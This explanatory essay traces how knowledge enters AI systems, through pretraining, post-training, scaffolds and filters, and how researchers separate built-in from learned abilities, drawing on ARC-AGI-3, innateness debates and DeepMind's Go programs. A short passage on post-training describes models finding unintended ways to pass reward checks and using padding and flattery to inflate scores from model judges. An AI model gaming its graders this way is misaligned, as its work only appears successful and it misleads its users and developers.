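# Telling Built-In Knowledge from Learned Knowledge in AI Systems

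## How knowledge gets into an AI system

In artificial intelligence research, attribution means finding out which part of an AI system, or which stage of its development, accounts for a behavior. When a chatbot solves a hard puzzle or refuses to explain how to pick a lock, the knowledge involved may be built in, meaning that its designers chose to put it there, or learned, meaning that the system acquired it from data or experience. Usually there is some of both, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell how much of each.

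The typical AI system of 2026 is an agent, which consists of a language model and software that lets the model search the web, run code, and keep notes. The language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build an agent in stages, and knowledge can enter at each stage.

### Training the model

Development starts with the architecture, the plan of the neural network. A network consists of layers of small processing units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers. The transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the network pick out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence. Designers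 choose the size of the network, how its parts connect, and the learning algorithm, which is the rule for changing the weights after each mistake. The system has not learned anything yet. In the standard pipeline, as described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the weights start as random numbers.

During pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The designers' main decision at this stage is what text to include and in what proportions. These decisions are unusually easy to see in Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the developers published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned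 text and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion, including a new collection of academic papers converted from PDF. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens heavy in math, code and general-knowledge questions. The team deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in this smaller batch to prepare the model for later training. An ability that first appears late in development may therefore stem from text chosen weeks earlier.

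An AI system acquires most of what it will ever know about the world during pretraining, as a by-product of prediction. The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that may respond to a quiz question with another one, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training data.

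Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that responds to instructions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample instructions. Next comes preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of its own answers, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the outcome, for instance by testing whether the code it wrote works. If the model succeeds, it receives a reward that reinforces whatever it did.

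The designer supplies less with each successive method. A demonstration contains the answer, whereas a verifiable reward only checks it, so the model has to find its own way to pass, possibly one the designer did not foresee and would not have wanted. *What Broke & Why* points out a similar weakness in preference tuning: the judge that assigns the rewards is usually a model too, and padding and flattery can inflate its scores. Such training can unintentionally make a system skilled at getting high scores from judges.

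Post-training takes much less time than the stages before it. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages, and about 9 days for post-training. They still saw gains from each of the three post-training methods in the version that reasons step by step, so a stage's length is a poor guide to how much it contributes.

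Developers can also use a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The designers choose the teacher, and the student acquires habits that originated in the teacher's training, possibly at another company.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Exceptions include Olmo 3 and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which releases six models with their training data, logs and intermediate versions, partly so that researchers can study how each ingredient affects the final model. The public knows little about how developers made most of the leading commercial models, so anyone who wants to know where one of these models got an ability has to infer it from the model's behavior.

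### What surrounds the model

Developers instruct a finished model through the system prompt, a text placed before whatever the user types. The designer chooses every word of it, and the model reads it afresh in every conversation. A shop's chatbot, for example, may know the returns policy because someone typed it into the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the chatbot no longer knows the policy if someone deletes that paragraph.

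The scaffold, which many sources call a "harness", is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Its designers decide which tools the model can use, which parts of its earlier work it receives, and when the software runs it again. ChatGPT shows the difference between a model and a system: GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT combined several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. The scaffold doesn't permanently change the model, but the two together may do things that the model alone cannot. For example, if an agent never forgets an appointment, the reason may be that its scaffold includes a calendar program.

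Many systems also have filters that detect and block harmful material on its way into or out of the model. The designer decides what counts as harmful and how strict the filter should be. Filters complicate attribution because a refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that blocked an answer the model would have given. The two look much the same to the user, but only a refusal that comes from training is evidence about the model.

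An agent also learns once it starts work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short batches of moves, then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts into files. Its weights are not trained on the test games. What it learns about a particular game is therefore stored in plain text that a person could read, while the routine of guessing, testing and recording is part of the agent's design.

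Sometimes the model also invents the format of its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* documents that when GPT-6 Astra played similar games, it kept track of them in a compressed shorthand it made up on the spot. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. The testers had let the model carry notes forward and decide what to put in them. Other systems go further and retrain their weights on a task while working on it, a technique called test-time training.

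After release, developers repeat the process on a smaller scale. They study how people use the system, fine-tune the model again and connect it to databases of recent facts. A few months later, a system with the same name may have different knowledge, acquired in different ways.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The training set is the material a system learns from. A held-out test uses material the developers kept out of the training set, so a good result cannot come from remembering the answers. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed to see what changes. Deleting the shop's system prompt and asking about returns again would be a very small ablation.

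It is hard to keep a test out of the training data when that data includes much of the web. For a series of reinforcement learning experiments, Ettinger and colleagues had to screen their new training problems against the pretraining and midtraining data, because a model already trained on a problem may seem to improve at it for reasons unrelated to the new training.

### ARC-AGI-3

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark, comes up often in arguments about built-in and learned knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, rather than how much skill it already has. The first two versions consisted of still puzzles on colored grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents the third version, which consists of games. The foundation is a nonprofit that Chollet founded with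 Mike Knoop.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. The player has up to five action keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell, and the grid changes only when the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover by trying what the keys do and what counts as winning. The system prompt at launch read, in part, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and lets the player get used to the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

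ARC-AGI-3 tries to limit the knowledge a player needs beforehand to what nearly every person has, and then to measure what the player learns beyond that. Its games contain no letters or numbers, no recognizable pictures of flowers or keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". They do rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals.

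The 135 games are divided into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models. This requires sending the games to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are fully private and are used in the foundation's yearly competition. The private games were designed to overlap little with the public ones, so preparing on the public games should not help much. ARC Prize has given conflicting descriptions of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as the easier ones, but the *Official Testing Policy* says the public set is harder than the semi-private one. A gap between a system's public and semi-private scores is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing which description is right.

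The score has the name relative human action efficiency. It compares the number of actions the AI needs to finish a level with the number a person needs on a first attempt, and it squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, its square is 0.01, and the AI scores 1% for that level. With 20 actions it would have scored 25%. The squaring is meant to penalize blind trial and error, since a plain ratio would give half credit to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person.

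ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning or tool use between moves, so a system may deliberate for as long as its budget lasts. The score measures how much experience of a game the system needed, not how much computation it used to process that experience.

A level's score cannot exceed 115%, which limits the value of a lucky shortcut. Within a game, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A system that clears the first five levels of a six-level game but not the last can therefore score at most 15/21 of the full mark, about 71%. The total score is the average over all games.

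The human side of the ratio comes from members of the public, around ten for most games, who played each game once at a testing center in San Francisco. The foundation first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation later switched to the median because, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach. It also describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. All ten players finished the game code-named r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Since the median on a level includes only players who completed it, an AI that scores 100% is doing better than a typical member of the public, who would have failed some of the games.

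When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, though with a more generous scaffold than the foundation's standard one. The choice of scaffold had been disputed since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Further down the table, ARC Prize's *Results* list Claude Sonnet 5.5, a general-purpose commercial model from Anthropic, at 72.44%. That is close to the 72.56% with which the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Tufa's entry was open-source software for a contest on this type of game, and it had to run without an internet connection. The two scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is only approximate. Sonnet may owe its score to the breadth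 of its pretraining, or to practice on similar games. The competition entry may owe more to engineers who thought hard about what such games require. Frieder, whose own entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, credited that result to many design and training choices together and not to any single component. It is also possible that both systems worked out most of the rules as they played. The scores would be the same in each case, so other evidence is needed to tell which explanation is true.

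## What "built in" and "learned" can mean

People who ask whether an AI system's ability is built in or learned are usually asking two questions at once. The first is how the knowledge got into the system. A programmer may have written it as code, training may have put it into the weights, or the system may have picked it up while running. The second is who or what supplied the knowledge, which may be the designers, data about the world, or the system's own trial and error. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. For example, when a company's staff write 1,000 example answers for a chatbot to imitate, the designers supply the knowledge, but it enters through training.

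Engineers who deliberately add human knowledge to learning systems also keep these questions separate. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of that work, sorts systems by where the knowledge comes from, what form it takes (such as logical rules or simulation results) and where it enters the learning process. For instance, engineers could put the law of gravity into a system as an equation in the program or as simulations of falling objects in the training data. They supply the law in both cases, but only the system trained on simulations has to learn it.

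Every combination of route and supplier is possible:

| | Supplied by the designers | Supplied by the world's data | Supplied by the system's own exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Written as code** | A calendar program in an agent's scaffold | A chess program's table of opening moves, compiled from recorded games | A script that an agent wrote and developers copied into the next release |
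| **Trained into the weights** | Polite refusals imitated from staff-written examples | The capital of Italy, picked up from web text | A way of fixing code that earned rewards in reinforcement learning |
| **Acquired while running** | A shop's returns policy, read from the system prompt | Today's weather, found by web search | What the action keys do in an unfamiliar game |

In the strict sense, "built in" covers only the top row, where a designer deliberately put the knowledge in the system and the system did not acquire it through training or experience. A chatbot that imitates staff-written refusals has learned them, although the designers supplied every word. Whether the returns policy is built in depends on what counts as the system. The language model acquires the policy by reading it at the start of each conversation, but the shop's chatbot as a whole includes the prompt, so it has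 had the policy since it launched.

### Marcus's formula

The psychologist Gary Marcus has tried to make the contrast more precise. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letter *a* stands for the algorithms a system starts with, including its learning algorithm, and *r* stands for its representational formats, the forms in which it receives and stores information. A Go program might receive the board as a grid of points or as raw pixels from a camera. The letter *k* stands for knowledge present at the start, such as the fact that turning a Go board by 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning. Everything else is experience, *e*.

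According to Marcus, a true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to zero, with perhaps only an operation for adjusting weights in response to rewards. Marcus used the formula to argue that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, did not start from a blank slate, although its makers had said it did.

The formula works better as a checklist than as an equation, because *k* has no unit of measurement and nobody knows the function *f*. The categories also overlap. Marcus counts tree search, a way of exploring possible moves and replies, as partly algorithm and partly representation. The formula separates what a system starts with from what it experiences, but it leaves out who supplied the experience. Web text, staff-written demonstrations and games that a program plays against itself all count as *e*.

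### Why the built-in part cannot be zero

A small example from Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, shows why every learner needs something besides data. A learner of English hears that "The man is tall" becomes the question "Is the man tall?" Here are two rules that fit:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The next sentence is "The man who is tall is in the room." Moving the first "is" produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker would say. Moving the second, which is the main verb, produces the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" The learner cannot find out which rule is right by studying the first pair more closely or by hearing a thousand more pairs like it. A learner that gets the new sentence right without having heard one like it must have had some other basis for choosing.

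The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in general form in 1980. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than consistency with the examples seen so far. A learner without bias would have to keep every rule that fits its examples, and those rules would split evenly on the answer to every new case.

An example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows the even split. A bowl of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six of them and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four ways to label those two as tasty or not, and each bowl is tasty in two of the four. Without a bias, the taster can remember the six bowls but has no basis for predicting the other two.

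The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, extends the point to learners that do have a bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with three breakfasts. Each morning the learner guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings turned out. There are eight possible histories. Whatever method the learner uses, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Its average error is therefore

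(1 × 0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1 × 1) ÷ 8 = ½

which is what it would get by tossing a coin. Expecting tomorrow to be like today does no better than expecting the opposite.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average treats all eight histories as equally likely. Past breakfasts then carry no information about the next one, so the calculation assumes from the start that learning is impossible. They accept the more modest conclusion that no method working from data alone can succeed in every possible world, so each such method has a bias.

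They add that many standard methods need a model as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate rules that somebody has chosen, and one can show that some methods make better use of it than others. This helps with attribution, since the bias is an explicit input and one can ask who supplied it.

Marcus uses the no-free-lunch theorem to show that *a* cannot be zero, and adds that different algorithms suit different problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that one broad bias can serve a great many tasks, so each task may not need its own built-in machinery. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no such program exists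 for a million coin tosses, because the chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string can produce it is less than one in 500,000. The theorem averages over all possible datasets, and nearly all of those are like the coin tosses, while real data is far more regular.

Goldblum and colleagues then showed that neural networks also favor regular data. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still found patterns that held for new cases. Untrained language models, whose weights were random, already gave higher probability to simple continuations of a number sequence.

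So the unavoidable bias may just be a general preference for simplicity. I doubt this settles much in the grammar example, though, because simplicity depends on the format the rules are written in. The linguist Noam Chomsky considered the wrong rule simpler, since following it only requires tracking word order. For a learner that already represents sentences as nested phrases, the right rule may be just as short. In Marcus's terms, a general bias in *a* may pick out different rules depending on *r*.

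Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, reached a related conclusion from statistics. Leaving aside noise that no method could predict, a learner's expected squared error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the error that would remain after averaging the results from many different training sets. Variance is how much the result changes from one training set to another. A learner that assumes little can fit almost anything, including chance patterns in its examples, so its variance is high unless it has many examples. A learner with strong assumptions needs fewer examples, but it will keep making the same mistakes if those assumptions are wrong.

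Geman and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, stored as grids of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. One program classified each digit by finding the most similar known examples. When it measured similarity by counting mismatched pixels, it did about as well as a neural network. It did significantly better when they replaced the pixel count with a measure of how much bending it would take to make one digit match the other. Moving a digit sideways made no difference under the new measure, so the program no longer needed examples to learn that a shifted digit is still the same digit.

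Marcus cites this paper as showing that *r* can never be zero, but its claim is weaker. Geman and colleagues wrote that learning such complex skills from examples was "theoretically achievable" but needed too many examples to be practical. What counts as too many has changed a lot since 1992. Language models now train on trillions of tokens, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers handle many tasks that used to require separate, specialized designs. Unlike Mitchell's argument, which applies however much data there is, the one from Geman and colleagues weakens as data becomes more plentiful.

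### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Philosophers have long argued about the same contrast in people, usually calling what is built in "innate". Marcus mentions a count of more than two dozen meanings of the word and adopts one of the plainest, "acquired independently of learning". Ritchie's *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?* defends this definition against several objections.

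One objection involves an imaginary pill that gives anyone who takes it a command of Latin. The person hasn't learned Latin, but it would be odd to call the ability innate. Ritchie replies that the definition only has to work in the debate about whether children learn an ability or start out with it, which doesn't involve such pills.

Critics also object that nobody agrees on what learning is. Ritchie answers that we don't need a full theory if we can name conditions that all learning must meet, and proposes two. The process must receive input caused by the environment, and it must follow some rule for generalizing from that input. In part of the development of two-eyed vision in mammals, bursts of activity in the retina fine-tune the connections between eye and brain, and the changes follow a rule typical of learning. But the bursts arise inside the eye, not from anything the animal sees,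 so the process fails the input condition and Ritchie doesn't count it as learning.

Other critics complain that "not learned" is purely negative and doesn't explain where an innate ability comes from. Ritchie thinks they expect too much of a definition meant to mark a contrast. The people who propose an unlearned part are responsible for explaining it.

Nativists, who emphasize what is innate, and empiricists, who emphasize experience, agree that people are born with something. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* points out that something has to explain why humans learn about the world and rocks don't, and quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviorist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". But empiricists believe the innate machinery consists of a few general-purpose learning systems that work on every subject, while nativists believe it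 also includes many specialized ones, for example for language or for recognizing faces.

These views lie on a continuum. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, puts radical empiricism, which holds that only perception and general learning mechanisms are built in, at one end. At the other end is "massive modularity", the theory that the mind consists of many evolved devices for particular tasks, such as detecting cheats. Core knowledge, on which the ARC-AGI-3 games rely, falls in between.

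Chomsky's best-known argument for nativism uses the two rules for forming questions. Children never seem to try the wrong rule, and Chomsky claimed that a person could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that excludes it. If so, the preference for the right rule must come from the child. Critics reply that children hear more of the relevant sentences than Chomsky supposed, or that they can use general learning mechanisms to learn more from what they hear. Dupre also stresses that even if the child does contribute something, it takes further evidence to show that the contribution is specific to language.

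In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) applies this version of the debate to AI, and objects that hardly any empiricist has held the blank-slate view Marcus describes. John Locke thought the mind starts without ideas, but with memory and other faculties for working on the ideas it acquires. Buckner suggests judging an innate mechanism by the range of inputs it responds to. A prey detector that responds only to flies is very specialized, whereas a memory that can store any experience is general. Built-in parts of AI systems vary in the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism and a table of chess openings are both built in, but only the table contains information about chess.

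### Hard cases

A model trained on demonstrations written by its designers has learned from them, because the text reaches it from outside and the learning algorithm generalizes from that text, which meets both of Ritchie's conditions. The distinction between built-in and learned is sharp when it concerns the route by which knowledge enters the model. Who supplied the knowledge is less clear once the model goes beyond its examples. If staff write refusals to questions about picking locks, the model may also start refusing to explain how to hot-wire a car, even though nobody wrote that refusal. The new refusal comes from the demonstrations combined with what the model had already learned about locks, cars and theft, and how much each contributed is a matter of degree.

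When a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, what it picks up is also learned, but it may have passed through several sources. For example, a student's habit of apologizing may come from its teacher, which learned it from examples written by another company's staff. Both the teacher and the staff are correct answers to where the habit came from, but the teacher is the more useful one for the student's developers, because they can choose a different teacher.

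A written principle can enter by any of the three routes. "Never explain how to pick a lock" could be a rule in a filter's code or a line in the system prompt, which the model reads at runtime. Developers could also train the model by rewarding answers that comply with the principle. The weights then reflect what the model learned from that training, which may be broader or narrower than the developers intended. Deleting the sentence later would remove the rule from the filter or the prompt, but it wouldn't change the trained model. A written principle therefore doesn't prove that the behavior is built in.

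Tuning makes the distinction even harder to draw. A hyperparameter is a setting that the learning algorithm does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a network. If developers try 1,024 settings and keep the one that scores best on the test task, the test results determine the choice, even though the setting looks built in because a person typed it. Gordon and desJardins, who surveyed methods for choosing biases, treat a change of bias as a search one level above the search for a rule. In that sense the development process has learned from the test, even if the model never trained on it. It is important to say whether the model or the development process did the learning. Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, makes fun of definitions of learning so broad that they include evolution, since they leave nothing that could count as innate.

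The amount of information that enters through tuning is limited. A choice among 1,024 settings conveys at most 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A standard bound, which Goldblum and colleagues also use, limits how far the winning score can mislead. If developers choose among N finished systems by their results on n independent test questions, then with at least 95% probability

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln N + ln 20) ÷ 2n)

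With 1,024 systems and 10,000 questions, the added term is about 2 percentage points. With 100 questions it is about 22 points, compared with 12 for a single, unselected system. So tuning on a small benchmark can make a system look considerably better than it is.

Some biases are neither learned nor deliberately put in, although "not learned" and "put in by a designer" usually describe the same things. The untrained language models that Goldblum and colleagues tested already favored simple sequences. This preference resulted from decisions people had made about the network for other reasons.

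The simple contrast fails when knowledge passes from one system to another. Ritchie could set the Latin pill aside because children don't take one, but AI developers routinely give their systems something similar. If a company copies weights trained on Latin onto a new robot, the robot may know Latin from the moment it is switched on, without having studied it. Likewise, a tool that an agent works out how to write in one session can be available from the start of the next. Whether such knowledge is built in depends on which system we mean and when we say its history begins. For most purposes it makes sense to include the training of the weights in that history, so the robot's Latin counts as learned.

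## Knowledge in the architecture and the learning algorithm

A neural network's architecture can contain knowledge before any training. The standard example is convolution, a wiring pattern that engineers developed for images and later used for board games.

### Convolution

A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points. Suppose a designer wants a layer that reads the board and outputs one number per point, for instance to mark stones in danger of capture. If every output has its own connection to every point, the layer needs 361 × 361 = 130,321 weights. A convolutional layer instead uses a small filter, say 3 × 3, with nine weights. The program centers the filter on each point in turn, multiplies the nine values under it by the nine weights, and adds up the results.

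The saving depends on assuming that a point's immediate neighborhood matters most, although stacking several layers lets the network take in a larger area. Applying the same nine weights everywhere also assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network with separate weights could learn to spot a threatened stone in one corner and still miss the same pattern in the opposite corner, whereas a convolutional network applies what it learns in one corner to the whole board. It still has to learn which patterns matter in Go by adjusting the nine weights.

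Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the assumptions suit some games better than others. The rules of Go are the same all over the board and concern adjacent points. But in chess, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the board in one move. Marcus notes that even in Go the edges matter. Where the built-in assumption is wrong, the network has to learn the exceptions.

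### Structure without training

One way to measure what structure contributes is to remove the usual training. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) did this with a convolutional network that turns a grid of random noise into a picture. Its two million weights started as random numbers. Instead of training it on a collection of photographs, the researchers adjusted the weights until the output resembled a single damaged picture.

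The network eventually copies the damage along with the picture, but it gets the picture right first. Ulyanov and colleagues found that it fitted a natural photograph much faster than pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. The method therefore depends on stopping early, before the network fits the damage. With one badly compressed image, the blocky artifacts were gone after 2,400 steps and had returned by 50,000.

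Ulyanov and colleagues scored the results in decibels, where higher is better. In a test of enlarging small pictures fourfold, the network scored 29.90, compared with 28.43 for a standard interpolation formula and 32.10 for a network trained on a large dataset. On a second set of pictures, the scores were 27.00, 26.05 and 28.53. By this measure, the network's structure alone accounted for about 40% of the trained network's advantage over the formula. They thought the results looked closer than that, with most of the visible gap closed. They did not expect the network to fill in a missing face, since nothing in its structure describes faces.

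The built-in knowledge seems quite simple. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits broad, smooth variation before fine detail, so stopping the fitting early filters out the fine detail, including much of the noise. The sliding filters may not be necessary. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) describes a simpler network that has no trainable filters wider than one pixel and still fits a photograph faster than noise. Crediting "convolution" with the result is therefore too imprecise, because a convolutional network has several parts and this one worked without the best-known part, the sliding filters.

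Ulyanov and colleagues still fitted the weights, though only to a single picture. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) wanted networks that could do a task without weight training. In one task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the network must swing it upright and balance it by moving the cart.

Their program began with a population of very sparse networks. It tested each network several times, giving all its connections the same weight in each test and varying that weight between −2 and 2 across tests. It then ranked the networks by score and simplicity, randomly changed the wiring of the best ones, and repeated the cycle. The table compares the best network from this search with a conventional one on the pole task.

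| Average score | Separate random weights | One random weight for all connections | Best single weight | Trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Evolved wiring** | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| **Conventional wiring** | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |

When all connections shared a single random weight, the evolved network did far better than the conventional one because its wiring pushes the cart back toward the center whenever it drifts away. The wiring diagram shows that one group of connections does this by reversing the signal for the cart's position. This works for a wide range of weights, as long as the connections have the same sign. The network fails when each connection gets its own random weight. Gaier and Ha had first tried to evolve networks with separate random weights, and thought they had succeeded until they found a bug that gave every connection the same weight.

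In the terms of the previous section, the development process learned the evolved wiring, and the finished network started out with it. For the pole task, the search ran for 1,024 generations of 192 networks, so it could test nearly 200,000 candidates, and it kept those that earned the most reward. The search found the reversed position signal, which no designer had thought of. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) similarly shows that, in ordinary architectures, choosing which connections to keep can produce a capable network even if every weight stays at its random starting value.

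### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2016 and 2019, the AI company DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that used less and less human knowledge. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing itself. It used hand-designed features and "rollouts", fast simulated games that helped it judge a position. One network proposed moves and another estimated who was winning.

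AlphaGo Zero did without the human games, the handcrafted features and the rollouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A single network looks at the board and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the result, *v*. A tree search then explores possible continuations, 1,600 per move during training, favoring moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. The search produces better move probabilities, π, and the program uses them to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the weights to reduce

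(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win, and the second makes its first impressions more like the outcome of the search. A better network then guides a better search, and so on. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Master provides a closer comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. The human knowledge gave Master no lasting advantage and may have held it back, though we can't tell whether the human games, the features or the rollouts were responsible.

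Silver and colleagues removed more built-in knowledge in AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to rotate and reflect each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero didn't, because this doesn't work in chess. It also used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

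AlphaZero came out slightly ahead without using the symmetries, a result the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls interesting. The match doesn't show what the symmetries were worth, because AlphaZero had played 21 million training games of Go, over four times as many as its opponent, and the training procedure had changed in other ways too. The extra experience may have made up for the missing knowledge.

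AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out what the board would look like after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules in the search with three learned functions. One turns the board into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers change after a move, and the third uses them to predict good moves and the likely result. The numbers don't have to describe a board position, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

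| Program | What the designers took out | What they still supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AlphaGo** | | Human games, handcrafted features, rollouts, symmetries, rules, tree search, convolution |
| **AlphaGo Zero** | Human games, handcrafted features, rollouts | Symmetries, search settings tuned for Go, rules, tree search, convolution |
| **AlphaZero** | Symmetries, most game-specific tuning | Rules, a coding scheme for each game's pieces and moves, tree search, convolution |
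| **MuZero** | Rules for looking ahead | Tree search, convolution, a game environment that responds to each move |

### Separating the network from the training

AlphaGo Zero had a new network design and a new training method, so its victory over AlphaGo could have been due to either. Silver and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find out what the design contributed. They built four networks, one for each combination of two design choices. The network could be plain convolutional, as in AlphaGo, or residual, which adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it to later layers. A single network could both propose moves and estimate the result, or two separate networks could split these jobs. All four trained on the same games with the same formula, and then played using the same search.

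The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two jobs added about 600 more. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games, and one rated 600 points above wins about 97%.

All four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played after three days of training, so even the one with the old design benefited from the new training method. If it had had to generate its own games from scratch, they might have been worse, and it might have fallen further behind. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the network design accounts for 1,200 of the 1,446 points between the final AlphaGo Zero and the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

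Another experiment kept the design fixed and changed the training. Silver and colleagues trained a network like AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, was beating it within 24 hours of training. Design and training both mattered a great deal, and neither experiment shows how to divide the final score between them.

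### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa* (as a blank slate), because its programmers, most of whom knew Go well, had built in tree search, convolution, the symmetries of the board and the rules. Of these, DeepMind's earlier Atari program had only convolution. Marcus suspected that the Atari program would fail at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero's strength came partly from its extra built-in structure.

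The AlphaGo Zero paper does list the rules and symmetries as domain knowledge, and its more careful claim is that the program had no knowledge of Go "beyond basic rules". On that reading, much of the dispute is about the phrase *tabula rasa*, and Marcus is right that it was a poor choice.

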